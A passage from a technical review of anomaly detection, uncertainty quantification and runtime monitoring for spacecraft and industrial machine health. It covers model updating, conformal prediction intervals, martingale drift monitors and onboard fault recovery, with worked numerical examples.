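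How the buffer is filled also matters. De Canio and colleagues set its size at 10%, an arbitrary choice. They describe its contents as randomly selected in one place and as the most informative historical data in another. Random selection can easily lose rare behaviour. If a buffer kept each past event with a probability of 10%, a manoeuvre that had happened three times would be missing 73% of the time. The updated model could then flag the next such manoeuvre as an anomaly.

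A different approach protects old knowledge without storing old data. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for changing the network's weights to the error on new data:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (c/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before the update, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures how important the weight was for earlier data, and engineers estimate it from the average squared gradient on those data. The method stores only two numbers per weight, however long the mission lasts. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) discusses applying the method to the successive stages of battery ageing and reports no earlier work that did so.

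De Canio and colleagues measured only forecasting performance, although they present their results as promising for health monitoring in general. If an update also makes the network better at forecasting faulty behaviour, the forecast error during faults falls, and a detector that relies on this error, such as Telemanom, becomes worse at detecting them.

### How an updated model absorbs a fault

Suppose a reaction wheel's friction starts at 100 and rises by 1 every month because the wheel's bearing is wearing out. A detector raises an alarm when friction is more than 5 above the model's normal value, which for simplicity is the average of the model's training data.

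A model trained only on the first month has a normal value of 100, so the alarm comes in month 6. If engineers retrain the model every month on all past data, the normal value rises half as fast as the friction, and the alarm comes in month 10. With a replay buffer that keeps a tenth of the data from each older month, the alarm comes in month 15. A model trained only on the previous month raises no alarm even after three years, when the wheel's friction has risen by 36%, because friction is always just 1 above the model's normal value.

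A real network learns more than an average does, so these dates are only illustrative. But they show that forgetting older data has a drawback that forecast errors do not measure. The more weight an update gives to recent data, the faster a fault can grow undetected, and the worst case is a steady decline that ends in failure.

For this reason, Martinez and colleagues reject continuous updating for fault detection. They argue that the model of normal behaviour would learn from faults, making later ones harder to detect. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) reports the same problem in tabular data when a detector adapts to everything it receives. Sudden faults can also contaminate the model if nobody notices them before the next update.

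Martinez and colleagues propose updating a model only after a separate test detects a change in the data. They compared ten such tests with the changes four experts had marked in three years of data from 98 turbines. The test with the highest precision, 0.571, found only 32% of the marked changes. Two others found 82%, but between 59% and 74% of their triggers did not match any marked change. An operator who retrained after every trigger would often retrain unnecessarily.

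Even a correct trigger does not show what caused the change. The method of Portnoy and colleagues updates its model when false alarms increase and the process is known to be healthy. Plant staff can confirm that the process is healthy by inspecting it, but spacecraft operators usually cannot. However, nobody replaces parts in orbit, so spacecraft operators can rule out one cause of change that turbine operators must consider. Most harmless changes follow a command, a switch to a backup unit or a predictable season, so operators can look for one of these before they accept an update. If they find none, ageing or a fault is the more likely explanation.

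### Evidence for four safeguards

Engineers can run a frozen reference copy of the model alongside the updated one. In the friction example, the frozen copy would raise its alarm in month 6 whatever the updated model had learned. It would also keep raising false alarms after harmless changes, so its output is most useful as a prompt to investigate why the two models' outputs differ.

*When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (Mao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether updating a detector improves on leaving it frozen. The researchers ran 180 comparisons, using reconstruction detectors on nine datasets with four optimiser settings and five random starts. In each comparison, one copy of the detector learned from samples it scored as probably normal, and another learned only from samples labelled normal in the benchmark. Operators could not do the latter in practice because they do not have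 those labels. The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, a score between 0 and 1 that does not depend on a single alarm threshold, and counted an increase of more than 0.5 percentage points as a clear gain.

The ordinary updates produced a clear gain in 27 of the 180 comparisons, and the updates with perfect labels did so in 90. The effect depended mostly on the dataset. With perfect labels, the average change was +45 percentage points on GECCO, a water-quality dataset, and −9 on Daphnet, a wearable-sensor dataset. On the two spacecraft datasets, SMAP and MSL, it was −0.03. Each result is a median across a mission's records, so updates may have helped or harmed individual channels.

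Every set of updates with perfect labels reduced the reconstruction error it targeted, yet 75 of the 180 detectors became worse at detecting anomalies. Lower error on normal data does not help if the scores of anomalies fall just as much. Mao and colleagues did not test forecasting detectors, but their result is a good reason not to treat the forecast errors reported by De Canio and colleagues as evidence about fault detection.

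*CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) adapts a detector by training a small module that adjusts its input and output, while leaving the detector itself unchanged. The module learns mainly from probable false alarms, which are samples that score as anomalous but resemble healthy samples that also received high anomaly scores before deployment. Engineers can return to the original detector at once by switching off the module.

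CANDI used less than 2% of the test data for its updates. Its AUROC, the probability that an anomalous sample scores higher than a normal one, was up to 14% above that of M2N2, an earlier method that updates the whole network, as on one computer server (0.780 compared with 0.683). On data from a water-treatment plant, both methods scored about 0.89, compared with 0.827 for the frozen detector. CANDI's alarms were worse on another server, where at one threshold setting its F1-score (which weights precision and recall equally) was 0.107, compared with 0.662 for M2N2. The selection step could also still let the model learn a fault as normal, because early wear can look much like a healthy machine with a high anomaly score.

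Delayed updates compare today's data with an older model. In the friction example, a model trained on the previous month never raises an alarm, but one trained on the month six months earlier has a constant gap of 6, which is enough to raise one. *Process Monitoring Approach Using Fast Moving Window PCA* reports that this approach improved the detection of slow drifts in complex chemical processes. The method repeatedly refits a principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many channels by a few combinations of them, and checks each new observation against the model from N steps earlier. However, false alarms after a harmless change last as long as the delay, and a fault slow enough to stay within the limit over that period still escapes detection.

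Physical limits do not depend on what the model has learned. A reaction wheel's motor has a maximum torque, and friction close to that limit is dangerous even if it has risen so slowly that it looks normal to the model. Engineers can also require that the estimate of accumulated damage never falls, since nobody repairs the wheel. This rule must not apply to the friction reading, which can fall as well as rise. In Kepler's wheel 4, friction moved up and down for years.

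In *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back*, Fink, Nejjar and colleagues (2025) review models that learn under such physical rules. They find that the rules suit many kinds of machine but can oversimplify the physics or restrict a model too much. The evidence concerns the accuracy of health estimates, so it only indirectly supports using physical limits to check model updates.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model when an update does harm. The evidence for it is also indirect. Mao and colleagues found many cases in which the original detector was better than the updated one, so an old version is worth keeping. Their results also imply that forecast or reconstruction error is a poor trigger for rollback. It would be better to require every new version to detect a fixed set of known or simulated faults before anyone approves it.

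Reverting to the previous model version does little to help detect a slow fault. In month 12 of the friction example, the model trained on the previous month has a normal value of 111, and the version before it has a normal value of 110. Neither raises an alarm at the current friction of 112. Operators would need a version from at least half a year earlier, so they have to keep a long series of old models, including the first.

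### A detector that retrains every month

The detector in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* learns only from the previous month's data, which the friction example suggests is the most dangerous choice. However, it can start in the second month of a mission and needs neither labels nor a graphics card. Retraining took about 17 minutes a month on Mission 1 and 4 minutes on Mission 2.

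The two missions use different models. On Mission 1, an LSTM compresses and reconstructs sequences of 64 samples, and the reconstruction error is the anomaly score. On Mission 2, the software groups the data into clusters and scores each sample mostly by how isolated it is from its neighbours and partly by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. On both missions, the software removes extreme values before each round of training. This protects the model from sudden, large faults, but not from slow ones.

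The alarm threshold comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a dataset. The software takes the 98th percentile of the training scores, u, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which higher scores exceed it. The distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which determines how slowly the probability of very high scores falls. The threshold is then

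T_EVT = u + (σ/ξ) · [(p/α)^ξ − 1]

where p is the share of scores above u, about 2%, and α is the share that should exceed the final threshold, here 1%. If ξ is close to zero, the formula becomes T_EVT = u + σ · ln(p/α). With u = 1, σ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.2, for example, the threshold is 1 + 2.5 × (2^0.2 − 1) = 1.37.

Extreme value theory is most useful for estimating levels that the data have rarely or never reached, so it adds little with these settings. A month of Mission 1, sampled every 30 seconds, has about 86,400 samples. About 860 scores would lie above the 99th percentile, enough for the software to calculate that percentile directly from the data. A target of 1% is also high, since it would flag about 29 samples a day, although an operator would see fewer alarms because the software merges detections less than six hours apart.

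To prevent sudden jumps, the software moves the threshold only part of the way each month:

T̃_k = 0.05 · T_EVT,k + 0.95 · T_(k−1)

It then limits the change to 5% of the old threshold. If the scores settle at a new constant level, each update leaves 95% of the remaining distance, so 0.95ⁿ of it is left after n updates. Covering half the distance takes ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 = 13.5, or about 14 monthly updates. Covering 90% takes 45, which is longer than the 40-month test on Mission 2.

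The 5% limit rarely makes a difference. Smoothing alone moves the threshold 5% of the way to the new level, which exceeds 5% of the old threshold only if the new level is more than twice the old threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the new level is 1.8, the threshold moves to 1.04 and the limit has no effect. If the new level is 4, smoothing alone would move the threshold to 1.15, but the limit holds it at 1.05.

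The detector's threshold therefore adapts slowly, while its model relearns normal behaviour every month. The slow threshold prevents one bad month from making the detector much less sensitive. It doesn't help when a wearing bearing changes the data only slightly from one month to the next, because the model learns each change as normal and the scores stay low. If a harmless change permanently raises the scores, false alarms may continue for more than a year while the threshold rises to match.

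| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.852 | 0.721 |
| Recall | 0.408 | 0.621 |
| F0.5-score | 0.700 | 0.698 |
| True negative rate | 0.977 | 0.801 |

On Mission 2, a true negative rate of 0.801 means the detector was in alarm for about a fifth of normal time. This is far above the 1% target, which applies to the training scores and does not guarantee a false alarm rate. Merging detections may also have contributed, because it can join two brief alarms hours apart into one long alarm. The scores follow from the precision and recall in the table, so the precision must already include ESA-ADB's correction for time in alarm. Otherwise, the corrected score for Mission 2 would be only 0.59.

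The choice of models also benefited from hindsight. The researchers compared the two missions using their complete data, including anomalies. Channels varied much more on Mission 2 and formed clearer clusters, and the researchers cite these differences to justify using a different model for each mission. An operator in the second month of a new mission would not have this information. The researchers state that they did not use the analysis to tune any settings, and they suggest running a generic detector until there is enough data to choose a model. However, they report that generic detectors performed poorly in early experiments, so a new spacecraft might have weak protection at first.

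The scores are hard to compare with other results for the same missions because ESA-ADB tests detectors on the second half of each mission, while this study includes almost every month. On Mission 1, those months include an early period when most events were of one type and the score was above 0.9. An earlier industrial system with a fixed training period scored 0.424 on Mission 1 but 0.882 on Mission 2, well above the monthly detector's score there. The study did not compare monthly retraining with a frozen version of the same models, so it does not show that the updates improved detection.

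### Learning from other machines

A new machine has no history of its own, so engineers often start with a model from a similar machine. *Transfer learning applications for anomaly detection in wind turbines* (2024) points out that a turbine also lacks suitable data after maintenance, because an oil refill or a new component changes its normal behaviour. The study explores reusing on one turbine a detector trained on another turbine or a group.

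Fink and colleagues warn that models often perform much worse on other machines in the same fleet, because loads, environments and sensors differ. They review several ways to reduce this problem, which differ in the data they need from the new machine.

| Method | Data needed from the target | Other data needed | Difficulty for a one-off spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Enough unlabelled telemetry | Labelled data from a similar machine | No flight telemetry before launch, and usually only healthy telemetry afterwards |
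| Few-shot learning | A few labelled examples, often one to ten per class | Many related tasks or machines | No labelled faults until something fails |
| Domain generalisation | None | Labelled data from several varied machines | Few or no similar spacecraft |

Domain adaptation usually trains a network to convert telemetry from the old and new machines into similar features. One technique also trains a second network to identify which machine the features came from, and trains the first to make this impossible. Ideally, a fault classifier trained on the old machine's features then works on the new machine's.

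The method assumes that differences between the machines are harmless. If the new spacecraft already has a slow fault, adjusting its telemetry to match that of a healthy spacecraft can remove the evidence of the fault. Monthly updates can hide a fault in the same way. Even when there is no fault, the telemetry shows only how the two machines differ in normal operation, and a worn bearing may behave differently on each.

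Few-shot learning prepares a model to learn from very few examples. In its best-known form, model-agnostic meta-learning, the model practises on many small tasks, such as diagnosing different machines. For each task, it starts from shared weights θ and takes a training step on a few examples:

θ′ = θ − a · ∇L_support(θ)

where a is the step size and L_support is the error on those examples. The algorithm then measures the error of θ′ on other examples from the same task and adjusts θ to reduce this error across all tasks. The result is a starting point from which a few steps are enough for a new machine. It works less well if the new machine is unlike those in the practice tasks, and a different set of sensors usually requires training from the beginning.

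ESA-ADB illustrates how few examples a new spacecraft provides. On the six-channel subset of Mission 1, the first three months contain one anomaly and one rare nominal event, while the second half of the mission contains 65 events of 13 types. Even if operators labelled both early events perfectly, they would have examples of at most two types.

A related approach, zero-shot learning, needs no examples of the new fault. It matches sensor data to written or expert-defined descriptions of faults, so someone still has to foresee the fault well enough to describe it.

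Domain generalisation needs no data from the new machine, so it is the only method in the table that engineers could complete before launch. It identifies features that remain stable across several source machines. Some versions split each signal into frequencies and swap the strengths of those frequencies between machines, but keep their relative timing. The model then learns to rely less on features specific to one machine.

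This works only if the source machines vary in the ways that the new one will. Fink and colleagues add that most such methods in health management assume that every machine can have the same faults. A spacecraft that enters a new environment, or fails in a new way, breaks one of these assumptions. Ground tests and simulations can provide extra source data, but these data differ from operational data in other ways.

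Adapting models is much easier for a constellation of identical satellites, because early failures provide labels for later satellites and healthy satellites show what ordinary ageing looks like. If friction rises on every wheel in the fleet as the seasons change, the cause is probably shared and may be harmless. If it rises on only one wheel, operators have reason to exclude that wheel's data from the next update. This comparison would still miss a fault in the shared design, because every satellite would drift in the same way.

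## Measuring uncertainty and recognising unfamiliar data

Even a carefully updated model can be wrong about a machine that nobody can inspect. Health management software can give operators a prediction interval with each estimate and warn them when new data look unlike the training data. Both safeguards work well under familiar conditions but can fail when a new kind of fault occurs.

### Random wear, future use and limited data

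Bearing lives in the benchmark that Le and Nguyen used vary widely, which makes remaining useful life (RUL) uncertain. The six training bearings ran under three operating conditions and failed after 6,200 to 26,100 seconds. Their mean life was 15,760 seconds, with a standard deviation of 7,450 seconds.

Some of this spread is random. Bearings of the same type under the same load fail at different times because of small differences in metal and lubricant. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data cannot reduce it. Differences in use add to the spread, since a heavily loaded bearing usually wears out sooner. Engineers can remove the spread due to use only if they know the future load, which may depend on decisions operators have not yet made, as on Kepler.

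Limited data cause epistemic uncertainty. Six bearings give a rough estimate of the mean life, with a standard error of 7,450/√6, or about 3,040 seconds. Combining this error with the standard deviation of 7,450 seconds gives the uncertainty in a seventh bearing's life, √(7,450² + 3,040²), or about 8,050 seconds. With 600 bearings, the combined uncertainty would be about 7,460 seconds, nearly all from random wear and differences in use.

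The six records give no way to estimate how long a bearing would last with a type of damage that appears in none of them.

### How models estimate their own uncertainty

Many models do not estimate uncertainty. Salinas-Camus and colleagues found that a significant portion of the machine-learning studies they reviewed did not report it.

A deep ensemble is one of the simplest methods. Engineers train several networks, often five, on the same data but from different random starting weights. Each network m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² for the RUL. With M networks whose means average μ̄, the total variance is

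σ² = (1/M) · Σ σₘ² + (1/M) · Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The first term estimates the random variation between machines. The second estimates epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much the networks' predictions differ.

In the earlier example, a pressure reading means 100 remaining cycles if the compressor is worn and 200 if the fan is worn. Five networks trained only on engines with worn compressors might predict 97, 100, 100, 101 and 102 cycles, each with a standard deviation of 10. The total variance is 100 from the individual predictions plus 2.8 from the spread between them, which gives a 95% interval of about 80 to 120 cycles. If the fan is worn, the true value of 200 is far outside this interval. The predictions are similar because the networks were trained on the same engines, so their similarity is not evidence that they are correct.

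Monte Carlo dropout replaces the five networks with repeated runs of one network and has the same weakness. The particle filter in the Delft experiment, a Bayesian filter, measures uncertainty by the spread of its weighted wear curves. If none of the curves resembles the new fault, the filter still gives most of the weight to the closest ones. When those curves are similar to each other, the uncertainty interval is wrong despite being narrow.

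Uncertainty estimates can be accurate on familiar faults. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) describes a network that learns the variance from data. Its 95% intervals covered 93.5% to 95.2% of true values on the four C-MAPSS turbofan datasets.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, first under familiar conditions and then under conditions that were rare or absent in the training data. On average, the deep ensemble's 95% intervals contained the true value 96% of the time under familiar conditions but only 60% of the time under unfamiliar ones. The intervals tended to be wider where the errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they did not widen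 enough to maintain coverage.

A Gaussian process, another common method, widens its intervals as inputs move away from the training data, at a rate set by a function called the kernel. In one test, the methods were trained to estimate compressor wear in a simulated ship's gas turbine at speeds of up to 21 knots, then tested at 24 to 27 knots. With a default kernel, the Gaussian process's intervals contained every true value, but only because they were twice as wide as the full range of possible values. With kernels chosen by validation on the slower speeds, coverage fell to 80%. On a building-energy dataset, choosing kernels the same way raised coverage from 8% to 48%. Validation under familiar conditions therefore could not identify the kernel that would work best outside them.

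Methods based on decision trees do worse when an input falls outside the training range, because they keep predicting the value they learned at the edge of that range. On the building data, these methods trained on designs with up to 25% glazing. For designs with 40% glazing, their 95% intervals contained between 2% and 4% of the true values.

### Split conformal prediction for remaining life

Split conformal prediction builds intervals from a model's past errors, and it works with any model. Engineers first set aside n machines with complete run-to-failure records and train the model on the others. They choose one moment in the life of each held-out machine, predict its RUL, and compute the absolute error |ŷ − y|. They then sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where

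k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

Here, a is the accepted chance of missing the true value, and the brackets mean rounding up. If this error is q, the interval for a new machine runs from ŷ − q to ŷ + q. *Conformalized Transfer Learning for Li-ion Battery State of Health Forecasting* (2026) applies the same rank rule to an LSTM that forecasts battery health.

With 99 held-out engines and a = 0.1, k = (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90, so engineers use the 90th smallest error. If that error is 30 cycles and the model predicts 80 cycles for a new engine, the 90% interval is 50 to 110 cycles.

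The method works because the new engine's error can take any of 100 places in the ranking when it joins the other 99. If all places are equally likely, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces wide intervals. For an unattended machine, engineers may care only about overestimates. They can rank the signed errors ŷ − y instead and subtract the 90th smallest from each prediction. The true RUL should then be at or above the result 90% of the time.

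A finite interval requires a minimum number of held-out failures. With eight held-out machines and a = 0.1, k is 9, but there is no ninth error, so the only valid interval is infinite. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine machines, a 95% interval 19 and a 99% interval 99. Even if engineers held out all six bearings in the benchmark above, a finite interval could guarantee at most 6/7, or 86%, coverage, and no bearings would be left for training.

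Coverage also depends on which machines are held out. With 99 held-out machines and a 90% target, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. Measuring coverage on a limited number of tests adds more uncertainty. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) reports coverage of 95.24% against a target of 95%, with a confidence interval from 88.25% to 98.69%. These figures are consistent with 80 of 84 intervals containing the true value, and 84 tests are too few to rule out a true coverage of 90%.

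### Why time steps are not separate samples

All places in the ranking are equally likely only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every possible order of them is equally probable. Errors for engines picked at random from one fleet meet this condition, but errors for successive readings from one engine do not. If an engine is going to last 40 cycles longer than the model predicts, the predictions at cycles 100, 101 and 102 will all be about 40 cycles too low. Ten thousand readings from 20 engines therefore give far fewer than ten thousand independent errors, and perhaps not many more than 20.

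Lawal and colleagues calibrated split conformal intervals on C-MAPSS in two ways, holding out either whole engines or individual readings picked at random. In the second case, the model had trained on other readings from the same engines, so its calibration errors were too small. Coverage on new engines was 96% with whole engines held out and 90% with individual readings held out, against a target of 95%. In the worst band of remaining life, it fell from 90% to 78%. The less reliable intervals were also a quarter narrower, so they would have looked better to anyone who did not check their coverage.

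Keeping all of an engine's data in the same subset when splitting a dataset is an established precaution, used in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation* (2022). The paper's method for non-exchangeable data also gave less weight to errors from other time steps. The weight fell by 1% with each step of difference, so an error from 100 steps away counted for 37% as much as a current one.

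Setting aside whole engines for calibration does not fully restore the guarantee if engineers still pool thousands of readings from them. Lawal and colleagues' splits leave roughly 14 to 17 engines for calibration, fewer than the 19 needed for a 95% guarantee if each engine counts once. Their 96% result is good evidence that the intervals worked on this dataset, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will work on another fleet.

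Pooling can also hide large differences between machines. In *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises*, Liu (2026) used conformal intervals to predict the health of 124 battery cells one cycle ahead. Under random splits, the 90% intervals contained the true value in 90.6% of all test cycles. But coverage was below 85% for 28% of the cells, and typically 64% for the worst cell. On the dataset's official split, coverage for one cell was only 1.4%. A spacecraft usually depends on one particular battery, so average coverage across a fleet is of little use to its operators.

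### Coverage when conditions change

Under distribution shift, the new machine's error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose the errors are normally distributed around zero and a new condition doubles their standard deviation. A 90% interval based on the old errors then covers only 59% of true values.

Yang, Wang and Wang looked for this problem in ten bearings under changing loads and speeds (*Empirical Calibration and Conditional-Reliability Diagnostics for Bearing RUL Prediction under Operating-Regime Shift*, 2026). They built intervals from past errors, as conformal prediction does. The table compares their results with Liu's battery tests and two of the datasets from Lawal and colleagues. The ship turbine's intervals combine a Gaussian process with conformal calibration.

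| System | Target | Reference coverage | Changed or difficult condition | Coverage there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbofan engines | 95% | 96% | Fan fault not seen in training | 94% |
| Ship gas turbine | 95% | about 95% or more | Speeds above the training range | 54% |
| Bearings | 90% | 90% | Low load and high speed | 67% |
| Battery cells | 90% | 91% | Later batch with other charging protocols | 80% |
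| Battery cells | 90% | 91% | Different chemistry, laboratory and use | 29% |

The reference coverage for bearings is an average over all conditions, including the difficult one. Of the other disturbances Yang and colleagues tested, losing the raw vibration channel did the most harm. They raised coverage at low load and high speed to 94% by calibrating separately for each operating regime, but they chose this method after seeing the results, so it needs an independent test.

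The turbofan result does not show that a conformal interval would help an operator decide how long to use an engine with an unknown fault, although no model in the Delft experiment did as well after a similar change. Lawal and colleagues capped RUL at 125 cycles. The dataset with the new fault has 24,720 readings from 100 engines, and only the last 125 or so from each engine have a true value below the cap, so the right answer for about half the readings is exactly 125. The intervals were also about 80 cycles wide, nearly two-thirds of the whole scale.

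Coverage does not always fall. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) used domain adaptation to transfer a model to other conditions, and tested 95% intervals from a Gaussian process in three scenarios. The intervals covered 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8% of true values, and narrowed as the compressors neared the end of their lives. However, the published coverage pools all test windows, so it could hide poor coverage for an individual compressor, just as Liu's fleet average hid poor coverage for some cells.

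Weighted conformal prediction is meant to correct for a known change. It gives each calibration error the weight w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x), so errors from inputs that are more common under the new conditions count more. The new input also gets a weight, and for a 95% interval, the total weight of the calibration errors must be at least 19 times as large. Otherwise, the method returns an infinite interval, which is equivalent to abstaining.

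In tests by Lawal and colleagues, this method abstained on an average of 98% of inputs across the five datasets where conditions went beyond the training range. For turbofans with the unseen fault, it abstained on 37% of inputs, and its intervals contained the true value for 97% of the rest. Abstaining did not always remove the bad predictions. On concrete-strength data, the method answered for only 3% of inputs, and 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

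Liu tried weights based on each battery's early behaviour, batch and age. In familiar conditions, these weights raised coverage for the cell at the 10th percentile from 75% to 83%. They made coverage worse for the later batch and raised it only from 29% to 38% for the different chemistry. Liu concludes that the number of different batteries limits this repair, so recording more cycles from the same ones does not help.

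Another option is to adjust the intervals as true values become available. This works for battery capacity, which software can measure on later cycles, but rarely for RUL, because operators learn the true value only when the component fails.

### Monitors for unfamiliar data

A runtime monitor checks whether new inputs resemble the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. It can measure an input's distance from the nearest training examples, the error when a network reconstructs the input, or the disagreement among models in an ensemble. None of these measures requires the true remaining useful life, so a spacecraft can use them from its first day.

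Checks for unfamiliar data can only detect changes that appear in the inputs. Lawal and colleagues included data from a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian street, and trained their models on the readings up to the end of November. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, so a monitor that checked each reading against its usual range would have found little wrong. Yet the cold season and the ageing sensor had changed the relation between the readings and the true pollution. From December to March, the Gaussian process's 95% intervals covered only 69% to 74% of true values each month.

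A monitor that detects a change may not measure how harmful it is. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied eight classification tasks in supply-chain data during the early months of COVID-19. All eight underwent the same shift, but the loss of coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%. Standard indicators detected the shift in every task, but their values were almost unrelated to the loss of coverage, with correlations of at most 0.19. Telemetry may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to treat the size of a shift as a measure of risk.

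### Accumulating evidence with a martingale

A single odd reading may be due to chance, and a test repeated thousands of times will eventually raise a false alarm. A martingale test deals with both problems by accumulating evidence against the assumption that nothing has changed. A martingale is a sequence of random values in which the expected next value equals the current one, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

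Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, trained a network to judge which of two samples is more recent. If nothing has changed, both samples come from the same distribution, and the network can only guess. After n attempts with Sₙ correct answers, the monitor's value is

Mₙ = e^(Sₙ) / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ

The value starts at 1. Each correct answer multiplies it by 1.46, and each wrong answer by 0.54. These factors average 1, so guessing leaves the value unchanged on average. If the data have changed, the network is right more often than it would be by guessing, and the value tends to grow.

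Doob's inequality limits the chance that such a value ever reaches a threshold C:

P(Mₙ ≥ C for any n) ≤ 1/C

With a threshold of C = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the whole run, however many samples the monitor checks. This limit applies to each monitor separately, so for a thousand channels, engineers would need a threshold of 100,000 to keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 1%.

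Strong changes raise an alarm quickly. The value reaches 100 after 13 samples if the network is always right, and after about 26 if it is right 80% of the time. Raising the threshold to 100,000 increases the 80% network's requirement to only about 64 samples. But with this formula, the value tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time, so a network that is right 60% of the time would usually never raise an alarm. A version with smaller steps could detect such a weak change, but it would need about 230 samples.

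The false-alarm limit also assumes that samples are exchangeable while the machine is healthy. Telemetry changes with orbits and seasons, so a network could identify the more recent sample from the season alone. The monitor would then correctly detect a change in the data, but operators would get an alarm without a fault.

### The free-flyer experiment

Hindy and colleagues tried the method on a free-flyer, a robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and moves with gas thrusters. The robot imitated a spacecraft docking, using a camera to steer towards a target. One monitor checked the camera images, and another checked the robot's position relative to the target. They expected a worn camera to change mainly the images, and a new environment to also change the robot's path.

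The researchers simulated a degraded sensor by adding noise to the images, and a new environment by starting the robot about a metre from its usual position. They compared their monitors with an earlier martingale method that measures how unusual each sample is instead of training a network to compare samples. The table gives the average number of steps before an alarm.

| Change | New monitors | Earlier method |
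|---|---|---|
| Sensor degradation | 23.45 | 31.9 |
| New environment | 18.20 | 58.3 |

Neither method raised a false alarm. This is an early laboratory result using artificial noise, and radiation or dirt would affect a real camera differently.

The same researchers used a flight simulator to test whether knowing the cause of a problem helps to fix it. Noise in the camera images raised the error of a taxiing aircraft's position estimates from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the sensor reduced the error to 0.175, but general retraining reduced it only to 0.549. On most spacecraft, operators could not replace the camera and would have to switch to a backup or do without one.

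The diagnosis depends on which monitor raises its alarm first, because one change can trigger several. In the simulator, noise in the images triggered the image monitor after about 16 steps and the environment monitor after about 26. When the researchers darkened the images and added a brightness monitor, it raised its alarm first in only 89% of trials.

A martingale monitor is also too slow for sudden faults. If each sample covers one orbit of 90 minutes, even a perfect network needs almost 20 hours to reach a threshold of 100. Hindy and colleagues distinguish the monitor's task from anomaly detection, where a single dangerous event needs an immediate response.

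### When the unfamiliar input is the fault

A failing machine often produces unfamiliar data, so software that rejects such data may miss signs of the failure. *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (2023) treats several simulated jet engines as out-of-distribution because their wear went beyond the range in the training data, yet operators would want to hear about those engines first.

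Suppose software checks 10,000 windows of telemetry, of which 100 come from a machine with a new fault. The monitor rejects 90% of the faulty windows and 2% of the healthy ones, so it accepts 10 faulty windows and 9,702 healthy ones. For the accepted windows, the prediction intervals cover 95% of true values when the machine is healthy and none when it is faulty. Overall coverage is therefore 94.9%, and the intervals seem to work almost perfectly even though every interval for the faulty machine is wrong.

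The rejections themselves help identify faults. In this example, the monitor rejects 288 windows, and 90 of them (31%) are faulty, compared with 1% of all windows. A rejected window is therefore about 30 times as likely to be faulty as a window chosen at random. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator* (2025) applies the same link to turbofan engines, using a model's uncertainty as an additional sign of wear.

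Most rejected windows in the example are still healthy, so software should not report each one as a fault. Sensor errors and commanded manoeuvres can also produce unfamiliar data. The software can withhold its RUL estimate, since the model has no basis for one, but it should still report that the data are unfamiliar and name the channels responsible. Whether the machine should change its behaviour depends on the consequences of waiting for people to examine the data.

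## Acting on a health estimate without an operator

Waiting for people does little harm when a fault develops over months, as friction did in Kepler's wheel 4, but the whole machine can be lost if a fault develops in minutes. Spacecraft therefore carry fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR), the onboard functions that detect a fault, locate it and put the system in a safe or working state. Conventional FDIR compares single signals with thresholds and triggers a recovery action when a signal crosses one (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2025). A learned monitor could detect subtler faults, but if it controls the response, its false alarms change what the spacecraft does.

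### From alarm to recovery

The battery protection on NASA's satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) is a typical example. Hayden, Sweet and Shulman describe its rules in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*. The software first waits for three violations in a row to confirm a problem. If the battery's charge is below 85%, it sends a warning message. If the charge is between 30% and 70%, it runs a stored sequence of commands that switches off equipment to reduce the load and then puts the satellite in safe mode.

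These rules do almost nothing to isolate a fault. Each one checks a single measurement, so losing one power supply can set off many alarms at once, none of which identifies the cause. The rules also cannot distinguish a failed component from a failed sensor.

Livingstone 2, a diagnosis program that NASA tested on the same satellite, isolates faults by reasoning from a model that engineers wrote. If an instrument cover fails to open and its power supply is dead, the program identifies only the power supply as faulty, because a working cover would also stay shut without power. This matters for recovery because switching to a spare cover motor would not open the cover.

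Learned monitors can also help locate faults. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) proposes a neural network that monitors four reaction wheels and has an extra output that indicates the probable source of an anomaly. The paper calls this kind of explanation a foundational requirement for trusting onboard autonomy. It would help engineers review an action afterwards, but without an operator, nobody reads it before the software acts.

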